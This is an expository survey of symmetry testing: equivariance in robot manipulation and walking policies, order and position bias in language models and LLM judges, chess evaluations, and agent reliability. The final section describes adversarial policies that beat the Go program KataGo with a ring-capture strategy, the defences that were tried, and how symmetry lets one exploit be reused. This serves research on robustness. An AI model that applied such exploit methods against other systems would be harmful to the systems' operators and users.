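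### Choosing the group

Most robot tests use one of three symmetries. Rotating a tabletop scene about the vertical axis doesn't change the effect of gravity, so the gripper's path should rotate with the scene. Mirroring a walking robot swaps its left and right limbs. Mirroring a two-armed robot swaps the roles of its arms. Mirror symmetry fails if the robot's body is clearly asymmetric or the task requires a particular side, as Yu, Wang and colleagues warn in *SSR* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to cross stairs and gaps.

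Objects can have symmetries too. *Morphological Symmetries of Deformable Objects* (Morandi, Friedl and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for robots that handle cloth or rope, which keeps only the transformations that leave every part of the problem unchanged. The parts are the object's shape, weight and material, its surroundings, the task, and the points that represent the object in the computer. A square cloth has 16 symmetries by shape alone, including those that turn it over. A heavier hem along one edge reduces these to four. Laying the hemmed cloth on a table rules out turning it over, so only "do nothing" and one mirror reflection remain.

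### Transforming inputs and actions

In the table below, x points forward, y left and z up. The mirror rules follow Morandi et al. and Yu et al. The matrix M changes the sign of y, and the matrix Q applies the turn.

| Quantity | Left-right mirror | Turn about the vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Position, velocity or force | (x, −y, z) | x and y turn, z stays |
| Angular velocity or torque vector | (−x, y, −z) | x and y turn, z stays |
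| Gripper orientation matrix R | MRM | QR |
| Gripper opening | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Walking command (forward, sideways, turning) | Last two change sign | Unchanged, if measured from the robot |
| Joint angles | Sides swap, some signs change | No simple rule for a fixed arm |
| Picture from straight above | Flips | Turns |
| Picture from a slanted camera | Flips, if the camera is on the mirror plane | No exact rule |

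A mirror symmetry of the robot also swaps the readings of its two hands, but a mirror symmetry of the object alone does not.

Whether a joint angle changes sign under reflection depends on how the manufacturer defined the joint's axis. In Yu and colleagues' robot, a left knee angle of 0.4 radians becomes a right knee angle of 0.4, but a left hip roll of 0.1 becomes a right hip roll of −0.1. Joint torques follow the same sign rules as joint angles. The waist has no partner, so its angle stays in place and changes sign. *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the waist as unchanged, which is right for a joint that bends the trunk forward but wrong for one that turns it. A test that uses the same wrong rule as the network can't reveal the error, but displaying a pose and its mirror image on a model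 of the robot usually can.

Many walking policies also receive a clock signal that sets which foot should be on the ground. Mirroring swaps the feet, so it must also shift the clock by half a cycle.

Some inputs have no exact transformation rule. When the scene is rotated, an arm bolted to a table doesn't turn with it, and several sets of joint angles may reach the new gripper pose. Comparing gripper poses instead of joint angles avoids this problem. Flipping a head camera's image is correct only if the camera sits on the robot's midline and faces the shared workspace, as Zhang, Mohan and colleagues assume in *EquiBim* (2026), a study of two-armed robots.

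*SAVLA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) handles slanted cameras by warping the picture as if the tabletop had turned. The warp is accurate for points on the table but misplaces anything that stands above it. The policy estimates how far a scene has turned and warps the picture back to a standard view. Across 13 angles of up to 30 degrees either way, it succeeded in 90.4% of simulated runs. Supplying the exact angle raised this to only 90.9%, while supplying a true picture from the standard view raised it to 97.3%. Most of the traceable loss therefore came from the warp.

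### EquiVLA's measurements

*EquiVLA*, published in June 2026, gives GR00T N1.5 an equivariant action head (the part of the network that outputs movements) and makes its image processing nearly equivariant. The error test used 500 recorded observations and eight rotations spaced 45 degrees apart. Other tests measured success on LIBERO and CALVIN, two simulated benchmarks for robot arms, and on a real robot.

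| Measure | GR00T N1.5 | With equivariant head | Full EquiVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean equivariance error | 7.754 | 0.837 | 0.284 |
| LIBERO success | 78.1% | 91.0% | 92.6% |
| CALVIN tasks completed in a row, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.89 | 4.03 |
| Real-robot success | 54% | not tested | 72% |
| Success in turned LIBERO scenes | 33.0% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| Training time for LIBERO (hours) | 5 | 11 | 17 |

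The error combines movement, rotation and gripper opening, so it has no physical unit, and only the ratios between the systems are meaningful. With the equivariant head alone, the error was 0.837 because the head still received picture features that changed irregularly as the picture turned. The error was larger at odd multiples of 45 degrees than at quarter turns. Blurring and cropping in the test pictures are a more likely cause of this difference than the one the paper gives. The paper attributes it to how its picture module assigns turned image patches to a grid, but that version of the system doesn't contain the module.

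The main LIBERO test doesn't rotate the scenes, so EquiVLA's 14.5-point gain on it is only indirect evidence about symmetry. The real-robot results are more informative. Each system attempted each of five tasks 20 times. Of EquiVLA's 18 extra successes, 13 came from two tasks in which the robot had to pick up blocks lying at arbitrary angles. In the shorts-folding task, where the angle hardly varied, each system succeeded 17 times.

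An appendix reports tests at 11 rotation angles from −25 to 25 degrees. At 10 degrees, both systems did much worse than in the original scene, and EquiVLA's lead widened. Averaged over all the angles, however, its lead was 10.7 points, compared with 14.6 in the original scene. Both systems failed almost completely at the largest angles, which left little room for a difference. The version with only the equivariant head did slightly better at 10 degrees than the full system (56.6% against 54.4%), although its equivariance error was three times as large.

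The appendix also describes the camera images as unchanged while the objects moved. This probably means the camera stayed in place. If the images themselves stayed the same, they showed the objects in the wrong places, and the test was faulty.

#### How much of the gain comes from symmetry

EquiVLA and GR00T N1.5 differ in more than symmetry. EquiVLA's equivariant head had to be trained from scratch because its layers can't reuse pretrained weights, which should put it at a disadvantage. But EquiVLA also uses more computation, taking 194 milliseconds per step compared with 64 for GR00T N1.5.

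EquiVLA's gain grew with the number of demonstrations, from 1.8 points with 10% of them to 10.6 with 40% and 14.5 with all of them. Built-in symmetry should instead help most when examples are scarce, and the paper concludes that it does, despite these results. One possible explanation is that a head without pretraining needs many examples before its symmetry helps.

In a closer comparison on LIBERO, Li and colleagues trained both action heads from scratch on the same frozen vision-language model, with about 100 million trainable parameters each. The symmetric system scored 91.6% and GR00T N1.5 scored 86.5%. When both were trained on only 10% of the demonstrations, the gap grew from 5.1 to 8.8 points, as one would expect if symmetry caused it.

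Their GR00T baseline also scored 8.4 points higher than EquiVLA's, so a weak baseline may account for part of EquiVLA's gain. However, the 5.1 points are not an estimate of how much of that gain comes from symmetry, because the two designs differ. Measuring that would require training EquiVLA's own head without the symmetry constraint, keeping its size and computation the same.

The evidence for symmetry is stronger when the scene is turned. In the 13-angle test, SAVLA reached 90.4% and GR00T N1.5 reached 41.5%. Training GR00T N1.5 on images rendered at the same 13 angles raised its result to 74.5%. To turn the scene, the researchers moved the camera around it and converted the robot's readings and actions to match, which kept every object within reach. The advantage was less certain on a real arm. Success across seven angles rose from 47.9% to 57.1%, but with 140 trials per system, the 95%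 interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 21 points.

### The shirt-folding trial

In November 2026, Morandi and colleagues reported a trial in which a two-armed robot folded a T-shirt in half. The mirror plane runs down the middle of the shirt, so in the mirrored scene the robot starts from the shirt's other side, and each arm keeps the same job. The researchers trained two policies on 12 demonstrations of one scene. One was an unconstrained network, and the other was a group average, which is exactly equivariant. Each policy attempted the fold ten times in each scene.

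| Policy | Demonstrated scene | Mirrored scene |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant | 10 of 10, error 2.6 mm | 10 of 10, error 6.3 mm |
| Unconstrained | 10 of 10, error 2.0 mm | 0 of 10 |

The error is the root-mean-square distance between the hands' path and the average demonstration, mirrored where necessary. The unconstrained policy was slightly more accurate in the scene it was trained on, but it failed all ten attempts in the mirrored scene. Its true success rate there is therefore below 26%, with 95% confidence.

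The first policy is exactly equivariant, so the rise in its error from 2.6 to 6.3 millimetres must have come from outside the network. Morandi and colleagues attribute it to a setup that was only approximately symmetric. The shirt, the sensors and the arms could all have contributed, and the trial doesn't separate their effects. The result does provide a baseline for other policies on the same setup, where an error of 6 millimetres in the mirrored scene would not be evidence of an asymmetric policy.

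Simulators also have a noise floor. The researchers ran pairs of mirrored manipulations in the Newton physics engine, then reflected one run of each pair back to compare it with the other. The two runs differed by 0.1 millimetres for lifting a rope, 0.9 for lifting a cloth and 13.9 for folding one. The researchers attribute these differences to contact and friction, which amplify small numerical errors. Models that learn an object's physics from video generally differed more, by 15 to 34 millimetres.

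### Walking robots

A tester can examine a walking policy's individual decisions or the gait they produce. Nie and colleagues did both on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot. They measured policy error, which is the equivariance error of the joint commands, and gait error, which compares each joint's command with its partner joint's command half a cycle later. They trained an ordinary policy, one with a penalty for asymmetry, and two equivariant policies, only one of which had a symmetric critic.

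| Policy | Policy error (radians) | Gait error (radians) | Speed error (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.308 | 0.225 | 16.4 |
| Penalty for asymmetry | 0.082 | 0.166 | 13.9 |
| Equivariant | 0 | 0.092 | 11.1 |
| Equivariant, symmetric critic | 0 | 0.079 | 9.9 |

One passage of the paper gives the penalized policy's speed error as 12.2. The ordinary policy took steps of 0.13 metres with one foot and 0.25 with the other. The policies in the last two rows have different gait errors, although both are exactly equivariant.

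*PhoneBot* (2026), which describes a low-cost humanoid robot, compares a whole rollout with its mirror image after shifting the gait by half a cycle. Adding mirrored copies of the robot's experience to training reduced the mean difference in joint angles from 0.254 to 0.003 radians, and the relative difference between left and right joint torques from 0.205 to 0.034. Some other measures combine asymmetry with other faults. For example, *Towards Dynamic Quadrupedal Gaits* (2025) adds the asymmetry between paired legs to a score for mistimed steps, so a bad score could come from either.

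A simpler test uses mirrored commands and needs only the robot's path. If the robot walks diagonally to the left and then to the right, the two paths should be mirror images. Nie and colleagues gave commands in eight directions and found that the penalized policy tended to veer left. Yu and colleagues also commanded turns on the spot. Without symmetry training, their robot drifted and always led with the same leg. In *Phase-Based Multi-Gait Learning for a Salamander-Like Robot* (2025), a four-legged robot trained without mirrored data strayed far from both right-hand diagonals and turned as it walked.

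A command to walk straight ahead is its own mirror image, so steady drift to one side is also a sign of asymmetry. *ADAPT* (2026) measures sideways drift and change of heading under a fixed command, but compares policies by the size of the drift alone. A symmetry test should also record its direction. If a robot drifts 0.3 metres in each of ten trials, an even split between left and right is consistent with a symmetric policy, while ten drifts to the left suggest a bias. Having the robot walk the same line in the opposite direction helps to rule out a sloping floor as the cause.

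### Two-armed robots

In *Morphologically Equivariant Flow Matching for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation*, Siebenborn, Ordoñez Apraez and colleagues (2026) trained policies for the two-armed TIAGo++ robot on one of the two versions of each task and tested them on both. The policies received the positions and orientations of objects and grippers instead of images, which avoids the camera problems.

| Task | Ordinary policy: original, mirrored | Equivariant policy: original, mirrored |
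|---|---|---|
| Lifting a box (simulated) | 59%, 0% | 67%, 66% |
| Opening a cabinet (simulated) | 89%, 0% | 87%, 83% |
| Putting a can in a bowl (real) | 10 of 10, 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, 10 of 10 |

Training an ordinary network on mirrored copies of the demonstrations worked about as well as building in the symmetry, with 67% and 88% success on the mirrored simulated tasks. The zeros show that ordinary policies trained without those copies could not transfer what they had learned to the other side, but not how asymmetric a policy would be if people had demonstrated both versions.

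Zhang and colleagues instead penalized asymmetry during training. On eight simulated tasks, this raised average success by 2.7 to 9.5 points, depending on the type of input and action. On a real robot that passes a banana from one arm to the other, success rose from 3 to 6 out of 10 in familiar scenes, and from 0 to 5 out of 10 when the banana's orientation was mirrored and its position varied.

The penalty sometimes reduced success. In simulation, it lowered success at handing over a block by 15 points when the policy used images and output gripper poses. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the task is asymmetric because one arm steadies the block while the other performs most of the task. But unequal roles alone don't break the symmetry, because the arms can swap roles in the mirrored scene. The symmetry would break if the task required the same arm to give the block in both scenes. With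 the other three combinations of input and action, the penalty changed success on this task by only −1 to 2 points, so the large drop may have more to do with that one combination than with handovers.

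## Testing language-model agents

A language model receives its situation as text, and many texts can describe the same situation. A menu can list the billing team first or last, and a chess position can appear as a string of codes or as a list of pieces. Tests rewrite the text in ways that should either leave the model's decision unchanged or change it predictably.

### Exact changes and paraphrases

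| Change to the text | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Reorder n options | The model picks the same option in its new place |
| Exchange the options' labels | The model picks the same option under its new label |
| Swap the two answers that a judge compares | The same answer wins |
| Swap the two players in a game | The model makes the same choice in the other seat |
| Rewrite a position in another complete notation | The evaluation stays the same |
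| Paraphrase a request | The result stays the same, if the meaning does |

All of these transformations except paraphrase belong to exact groups. The n! permutations of n options form a group, and swapping two answers or two players twice restores the original. Converting between two complete notations is reversible because it loses no information.

Paraphrasing lacks the group structure of an exact symmetry. If a program rewrites "book the cheapest flight" as "find me a low-priced flight", the request becomes looser, and no rule recovers the original. Further paraphrases can change the meaning more. Someone has to judge whether the meaning survived, and when the model's answers differ, the error may be in that judgement rather than in the model.

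Suppose a model is Player 1 in a game where each player picks red or blue, and the text lists both players' payoffs. To swap the players correctly, the tester makes the model Player 2 and exchanges the players' choices and payoffs throughout the list. The model then faces the same problem, so it should pick red with the same probability as before. Renaming the colours also leaves the problem unchanged, but renaming "cooperate" to "blue" may not, because the word "cooperate" is a clue to what another reader of the same text will do.

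Reordering can also change the task. An option such as "all of the above" depends on its position in the list, and a question about "the second picture" depends on the order of the pictures. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, screened two sets of multi-image questions for such references and had to exclude 52 of the 70 questions in one set.

### Separating content from position

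Suppose a model routes a customer's request to billing, engineering or retention. The tester shows the three teams in three orders, so that each team appears once in each place, and records the probabilities:

| Order shown | Billing | Engineering | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing, engineering, retention | 0.65 (first) | 0.20 (second) | 0.15 (third) |
| Engineering, retention, billing | 0.40 (third) | 0.50 (first) | 0.10 (second) |
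| Retention, billing, engineering | 0.45 (second) | 0.20 (third) | 0.35 (first) |

The column averages show that the model favours billing: 0.50, against 0.30 for engineering and 0.20 for retention. The averages for the cells marked "first", "second" and "third" are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. All three would be 0.33 if the model had no preference for position, so it also favours whichever option comes first.

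Across the three orders, its top choice is billing, then engineering, then billing. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go et al., 2026) defines three measures that apply here. The pairwise flip rate is 67%, because two of the three pairs of orders give different choices. If billing is the right answer, average accuracy is also 67%. Worst-case accuracy counts a question only if the model gets it right in every order, so it is zero. A tester who used only the first order would have seen a correct answer and missed the order sensitivity.

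For n options, n orders are enough to put each option in each place once. Liu and colleagues use such a set, called a Latin square, because testing all n! orders soon becomes impractical. The three orders above are rotations of one list, so engineering comes right after billing in two of them, but billing never comes right after engineering. Testing only these orders could miss a preference that depends on which options are next to each other. With three options, running all six orders takes little compute and avoids this problem.

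Labels need a separate test. If the letters A, B and C stay in place while the teams move, the tester can't tell whether the agent prefers the letter A or the first position. The tester can distinguish the two by keeping the teams in the same order and moving only the letters. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites earlier research that found the letters to be one main cause of such preferences.

Position averages pooled over many questions can hide a model's sensitivity to option order. If a model leans towards the first option in one question and the last in another, the two leanings cancel out in the averages, though both answers may change when the options are reordered. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) measured both how often answers changed and the overall position imbalance under different ways of asking multiple-choice questions, and found that neither measure reliably tracked the other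 or accuracy.

### Separating order from chance

A language model may change its answer even when its input stays the same. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four model judges ten times on identical inputs at temperature 0, which should make a model always choose the most likely next token. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. If a tester reversed the order of the answers and 5% of verdicts changed, that would point to an order effect in Haiku but could be run-to-run variation in Sonnet.

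Repeating the same input measures this noise floor. Paruchuri and colleagues ask each question in six orders and count a flip if any two answers differ. As a control, they ask it six times in one order:

order excess = flip rate over six orders − flip rate over six repeats.

The number of different orders tested must equal the number of repeats of a single order. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, whatever the order. Six runs will contain both answers 47% of the time, but two runs will do so only 18% of the time. A tester who compared six orders with two repeats of one order would falsely find a 29-point order effect.

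When two Gemini models answered exam questions at temperature 0, reordering accounted for about 51% to 75% of the flip rate. The remaining flips also occurred without reordering. On questions about medical images, the first model's flip rate was 10% with reordering and 3% without it, and the second model's was 14% with reordering and 10% without it, so most of the apparent effect in the second model was chance.

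### Option order in recent models

Paruchuri and colleagues tested 18 models in May 2026 and found order effects in all of them. When they put the answer options in six different orders, ChatGPT 5.5 changed its answer on 9% of questions, Gemini-Pro 3.1 on 11% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 13%. The smallest open model, with 0.8 billion parameters, changed its answer on 79%. Reordering the evidence passages that came with a question had more effect on the same three leading models, which changed their answers on 13% to 24% of questions. These rates include changes that happen by chance, because the control that repeated questions without reordering them covered only Gemini.

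Liu and colleagues tested ten decision models, which return a probability for each option in a single pass instead of writing text. On hard exam questions with ten options, the models kept between 35.8% and 86.5% of their average accuracy when an answer had to be right in all ten option orders tested. OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy when sorting requests into 4 categories, but only 44.2% with 151 categories.

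Part of that fall comes from the measure. The researchers used as many orders as there were options, so the model had 151 chances to fail on the larger menu, compared with 4 on the smaller one. A model that went wrong in a random 1% of orders would be right in all 4 orders 96% of the time, but in all 151 only 22% of the time. The pairwise flip rate doesn't grow with the number of orders, so it is better for comparing menus of different lengths.

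*Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tested decision models and ordinary language models on image questions in three random orders. The open decision models gave the same answer in all three orders for 66% to 80% of the questions, compared with 55% to 57% for the language models they were built on. Training a model to make decisions seems to reduce its sensitivity to order, but much of it remains.

The difficulty of the questions also affects whether a test detects position bias. *Bits or permutations?* describes a July 2026 study that tested four commercial models on every order of the answers. Position bias was statistically detectable only where a model's accuracy was roughly 60% to 95%. Above that range, the model is right nearly every time, so changing the order can have little effect. Passing the test on easy questions is therefore weak evidence that a model would pass it on hard ones.

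### Position bias in model judges

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better. A tester can check such a judge by running it again with the order of the answers swapped. If the judge picks the same position both times, it has chosen a different answer each time.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, gave four judges 1,200 pairs of summaries of news articles. They kept the summaries to similar lengths, because judges tend to prefer longer ones, and put the article either before or after the summaries. When the judges had to name a winner, they flipped on 24% to 53% of pairs. In the results for three of the judges below, the last column gives the distance between 50% and the share of all verdicts that went to the first place:

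| Judge, position of the article | First place both times | Second place both times | Total flips | Imbalance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, before | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.2% | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, after | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, before | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5-mini, after | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% | 15.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, before | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% | 6.7 |
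| GPT-OSS-120b, after | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | 0.5 |

The judges tended to favour the summary next to the article, so moving the article reversed the preference. The direction of the bias depends on the prompt as much as on the model, so testers should use the same prompt layout that the judge will be given in practice.

The last two columns can differ widely. GPT-OSS-120b flipped on almost a quarter of pairs in the last row, but its flips went both ways and nearly cancelled. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists 21 judges by this kind of imbalance, from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. A judge with a low figure, such as Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.4 points, has no strong overall lean but may still make many flips that cancel.

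Norman and colleagues also found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that gave almost perfectly consistent verdicts on repeated questions but had imbalances above 10 points. Repeating a question measures only random variation. A judge that always picks the first answer will do so on every repeat, so its bias can be detected only by swapping the order of the answers.

A judge's position bias on one task may not carry over to another. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of summaries, seeing each pair in both orders. It chose whichever summary came second both times for 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times for one pair. In the study by Norman and colleagues, which used answers to general questions, its imbalance was only 4.1 points.

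If a judge can call a draw, the tester must also count pairs that are a draw in one order and a win in the other. When Zarei and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini an "equal" option, with the article first, outright reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs. But another 26.4% switched between a draw and a winner, so total disagreement rose to 39.2%.

The newest language models do better. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) compared seven language-model judges with eight decision models. It took the share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places and subtracted the share that changed on plain repetition. It called a judge biased only if the 95% confidence interval for this difference lay wholly above 5 percentage points. The five judges from 2026, among them GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, hardly changed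 their verdicts after a swap, while all eight decision models changed theirs.

That result comes from 439 pairs in which one answer was already known to be preferred, whereas the summaries in Zarei and colleagues' study were close in quality. Order should matter most for close pairs. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped matched the reference answer in 60% to 69% of cases, but verdicts that flipped matched it in only 47% to 51%, about chance. The new judges might still flip on pairs of similar quality.

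### Chess positions in text

Hu and colleagues first posted their chess study in December 2025. They ran several tests, including the half-turn test described earlier, each with 500 pairs of positions. The six models were GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2 Turbo. A pair counted as consistent if its two evaluations, after any expected change of sign, were within 300 centipawns of each other, roughly the value of a knight.

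In the half-turn test, no model was consistent on more than 10.6% of the pairs. The models declined to evaluate 1,367 of the rotated positions, compared with 355 of the same positions before rotation, nearly always on the grounds that the position was illegal. In 818 cases the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, which was never true. The researchers queried each input only once, so they could not measure chance variation. Chance would affect both versions alike, though, so it cannot explain the nearly fourfold rise in refusals after rotation.

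The more likely explanation is that the models misread the text. The standard notation, FEN, lists the board row by row, starting from Black's side. A half turn moves White's pieces to where Black's usually stand, and in 444 of the 500 rotated positions the White king was on one of the two rows furthest from where it starts. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned how these strings usually look more than the geometry of the board. The positions were also odd, since the researchers made them by playing random moves and then removing all the pawns.

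Averages hid most of the failures, because they left out refusals, failed calls and scores that claimed a forced checkmate:

| Model | Average gap on rotated pairs (centipawns) | Pairs in the average | Consistent pairs out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2,531 | 366 | 14 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1,047 | 104 | 53 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 997 | 32 | 8 |

DeepSeek Chat had fewer consistent pairs than GPT-5.1, yet the average makes it look more than twice as stable. GPT-5.1 looks worse because it answered more often, so the average included its failures.

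Swapping the two players should reverse the sign of a position's evaluation. The average error ranged from 199 centipawns, or about two pawns, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 786 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Rewriting the FEN string as a plain list of pieces affected the evaluations less. Grok 4.1 Fast was consistent on 54.2% of pairs and GPT-5.1 on 97.4%. The positions in this second test came from the openings of real games, which are easier to evaluate.

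These figures describe models from late 2025, and five of the six answered without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have since succeeded three of them, and DeepSeek is now on its V4 series. The improvement in judges suggests newer models may also do better at chess, but judging two paragraphs doesn't require reading a board, so only rerunning the chess test would show whether they do.

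### Agents that act over many steps

An agent that books a flight may search once or three times and word its report differently each time, so comparing its text or steps across two versions of a request would produce false violations. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) compares the final state of the system instead.

One task is to book Bob the cheapest flight from London to Paris on a given day. The simulated database has one flight at 500 and another at 300. After the run, a program checks that the cheaper flight has a confirmed reservation in Bob's name. The agent passes whatever steps it took to make the booking, and the same check works for every rewording of the request.

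An exact symmetry may require the final state to change. If the tester swaps the names Bob and Ann throughout the request and the database, the reservation that was in Bob's name should now be in Ann's, so the tester swaps the names back before comparing the two final states. The comparison should leave out details such as timestamps and random booking numbers but include side effects, because a program that checks only for Bob's reservation would pass an agent that also booked him a second flight.

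Gupta tested two agent designs on original and reworded versions of 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Light rewording swapped in synonyms or changed date formats or the order of the requirements. Medium rewording added paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell from 96.9% on the original wording to 88.1% with medium rewording, and GPT-4o did about equally well.

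The drop is 14 of 160 runs at each level, spread over only 20 tasks, so its size is uncertain. Both models are also old. Some of the changes are not symmetries. A request with distracting details or a correction in the middle is harder to follow, so an agent can do worse on it without treating equivalent requests differently. Comparing success rates can also miss differences, because an agent could fail on different tasks under each wording and still have the same rate. Matching the runs task by task would reveal this, provided the tester also repeats the original wording to see how often success changes by chance.

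Order effects can build up over a long task. Liu and colleagues ran their ten decision models on recorded web tasks, where each step is a choice among ten parts of a page. On 190 tasks with at least five steps, the most robust model's success with the parts in the worst order was 88.8% of its average success at the first step, but only 53.8% by the fifth. By the tenth step, changing the order changed the model's sequence of choices 46.6% of the time. Different sequences may still lead to the same purchase or booking, so the last figure probably overstates how often a user would notice a difference. Comparing final states would show by how much.

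## What a pass or a failure says about reliability

A failed symmetry test can prove that a policy makes mistakes, even if nobody knows the right answer. A pass proves much less, because a policy can be wrong in the same way in every version of a state.

### How large the error must be

Suppose an engine gives two equivalent positions the values x and y, which differ by d. The positions share one true value v, so

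d = |x − y| ≤ |x − v| + |y − v|.

At least one of the values is wrong by d/2 or more, whatever v is, because two errors smaller than d/2 could not add up to d. Leela evaluates positions on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). In the rare cases where Fluri and colleagues found a gap above 0.5 between its evaluations, at least one evaluation was off by more than 0.25. If the chance of a draw stays fixed, that is an error of more than 12.5 percentage points in the chance of winning.

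The true error can be much larger. Values of 0.1 and 0.6 are each off by 0.25 if the true value is 0.35, but by 1.1 and 1.6 if the position is lost and the true value is −1.

A gap of d in returns supports a stronger conclusion. As in the earlier comparison of equally easy states, the policy has a bug at the state with the lower return, where its return is at least d below the best achievable. But mismatched actions prove a mistake only if at least one of them has regret, and a badly wrong value may do no harm, since an engine that overrates every move by 0.25 still picks the move it would pick with correct values.

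### Errors that the test cannot detect

In the earlier split of squared loss, a symmetry test measures how much the outputs vary within an orbit, but not the error of their average. A policy can therefore pass and still be wrong. A robot arm that never moves passes every symmetry test, because reflecting the action "stay still" leaves it unchanged. An engine that gives a lost position a value of 0.9 in all eight orientations, when the correct value is −1, has a gap of zero and an error of 1.9. In the networks that Shen and colleagues tracked, variation within orbits usually made up less than a tenth of the loss after early training, so removing it would have left most of the error.

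A policy can also pass because it respects a symmetry that the task doesn't have. In Chang and colleagues' grid world, where fixed obstacles break the rotational symmetry, an equivariant learner chose poor moves in the affected regions. That learner would still get a perfect score on a test that rotated only the agent and its goal.

The more often faulty policies fail the test, the more reassuring a pass is. Suppose half of all candidate policies have a serious fault, and the test exposes 30% of the faulty ones and never flags a sound one. Any policy that fails is faulty, but one that passes still has a 41% chance of being faulty. If the policies are equivariant by construction, the test exposes none of the faults and the chance stays at 50%.

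### Superhuman Go programs

Go is a good test case because its rules have all eight symmetries of the square board, and the leading open-source program, KataGo, is close to symmetric by design. KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search. For the current position s, it averages the network's move probabilities over rotated and reflected copies of the board:

π_root(s) = (1/|S|) Σ g⁻¹π(gs),

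where S is a random selection of the eight symmetries and the sum runs over its members. If S contains all eight, the result is exactly equivariant. With fewer, one evaluation can be lopsided, but no orientation has an advantage on average. KataGo's sample settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, also lists random turning of the board before network evaluations as the default.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The first version got KataGo to pass too early and lose on points, but it lost all 1,000 games against a KataGo patched with a rule against early passes.

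The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's own training compute. The attacker found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits (steps of search) per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above human strength. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

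Averaging over the eight board orientations dilutes a blunder that appears in only one of them, but it can't remove a blunder that appears in all of them. The ring weakness seems to be shared by all eight. The researchers found that an attacker whose search accounted for KataGo's averaging did no better than one whose search ignored it.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One of the others trained attacker and defender against each other for nine rounds, and the other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Each defended program below faced an attacker trained or fine-tuned against it. One result for the December 2023 network comes from *Beyond the Board*, by the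 research group FAR.AI.

| Program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo with ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the table doesn't rank the defences. As of 2024, none of the defences withstood a newly trained attacker, but they worked well against fixed attackers and usually made new attacks take more compute to train.

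The successful attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. Humans find these variations about equally easy to handle, but what the programs learned about one did not carry over smoothly to others. Moving or enlarging a ring isn't an exact symmetry of Go, because distance from the edge matters, so a test of the board's eight symmetries would not have revealed this failure.

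### One exploit in every orientation

Symmetry lets an attacker reuse an exploit. Suppose a deterministic policy is exactly equivariant and an attacker knows a winning sequence of moves against it. If the attacker mirrors every move, the policy mirrors every reply, and the attacker wins again. A Go board has eight symmetries, counting the identity, so one exploit gives the attacker eight.

The same holds for tiny changes to an image that make a classifier give the wrong label. If adding a pattern δ to a picture x fools a rotation-invariant classifier, adding the rotated pattern gδ to gx fools it too. In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) prove the related result that an equivariant classifier is equally sensitive to small changes across an orbit, provided the transformations preserve lengths. They describe this as a foundation for robustness, but the classifier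 could still be highly sensitive at every point in the orbit.

An asymmetric policy may have weaknesses in only one orientation, which helps little if the attacker can choose the orientation. Suppose an exploit works 80% of the time in one orientation and never in the other seven. An attacker who knows this wins 80% of games. An equivariant policy with the same average weakness would lose 10% of games in every orientation. With an equivariant policy, a tester also has to search only one version of each position, and a repair in one orientation covers all eight.

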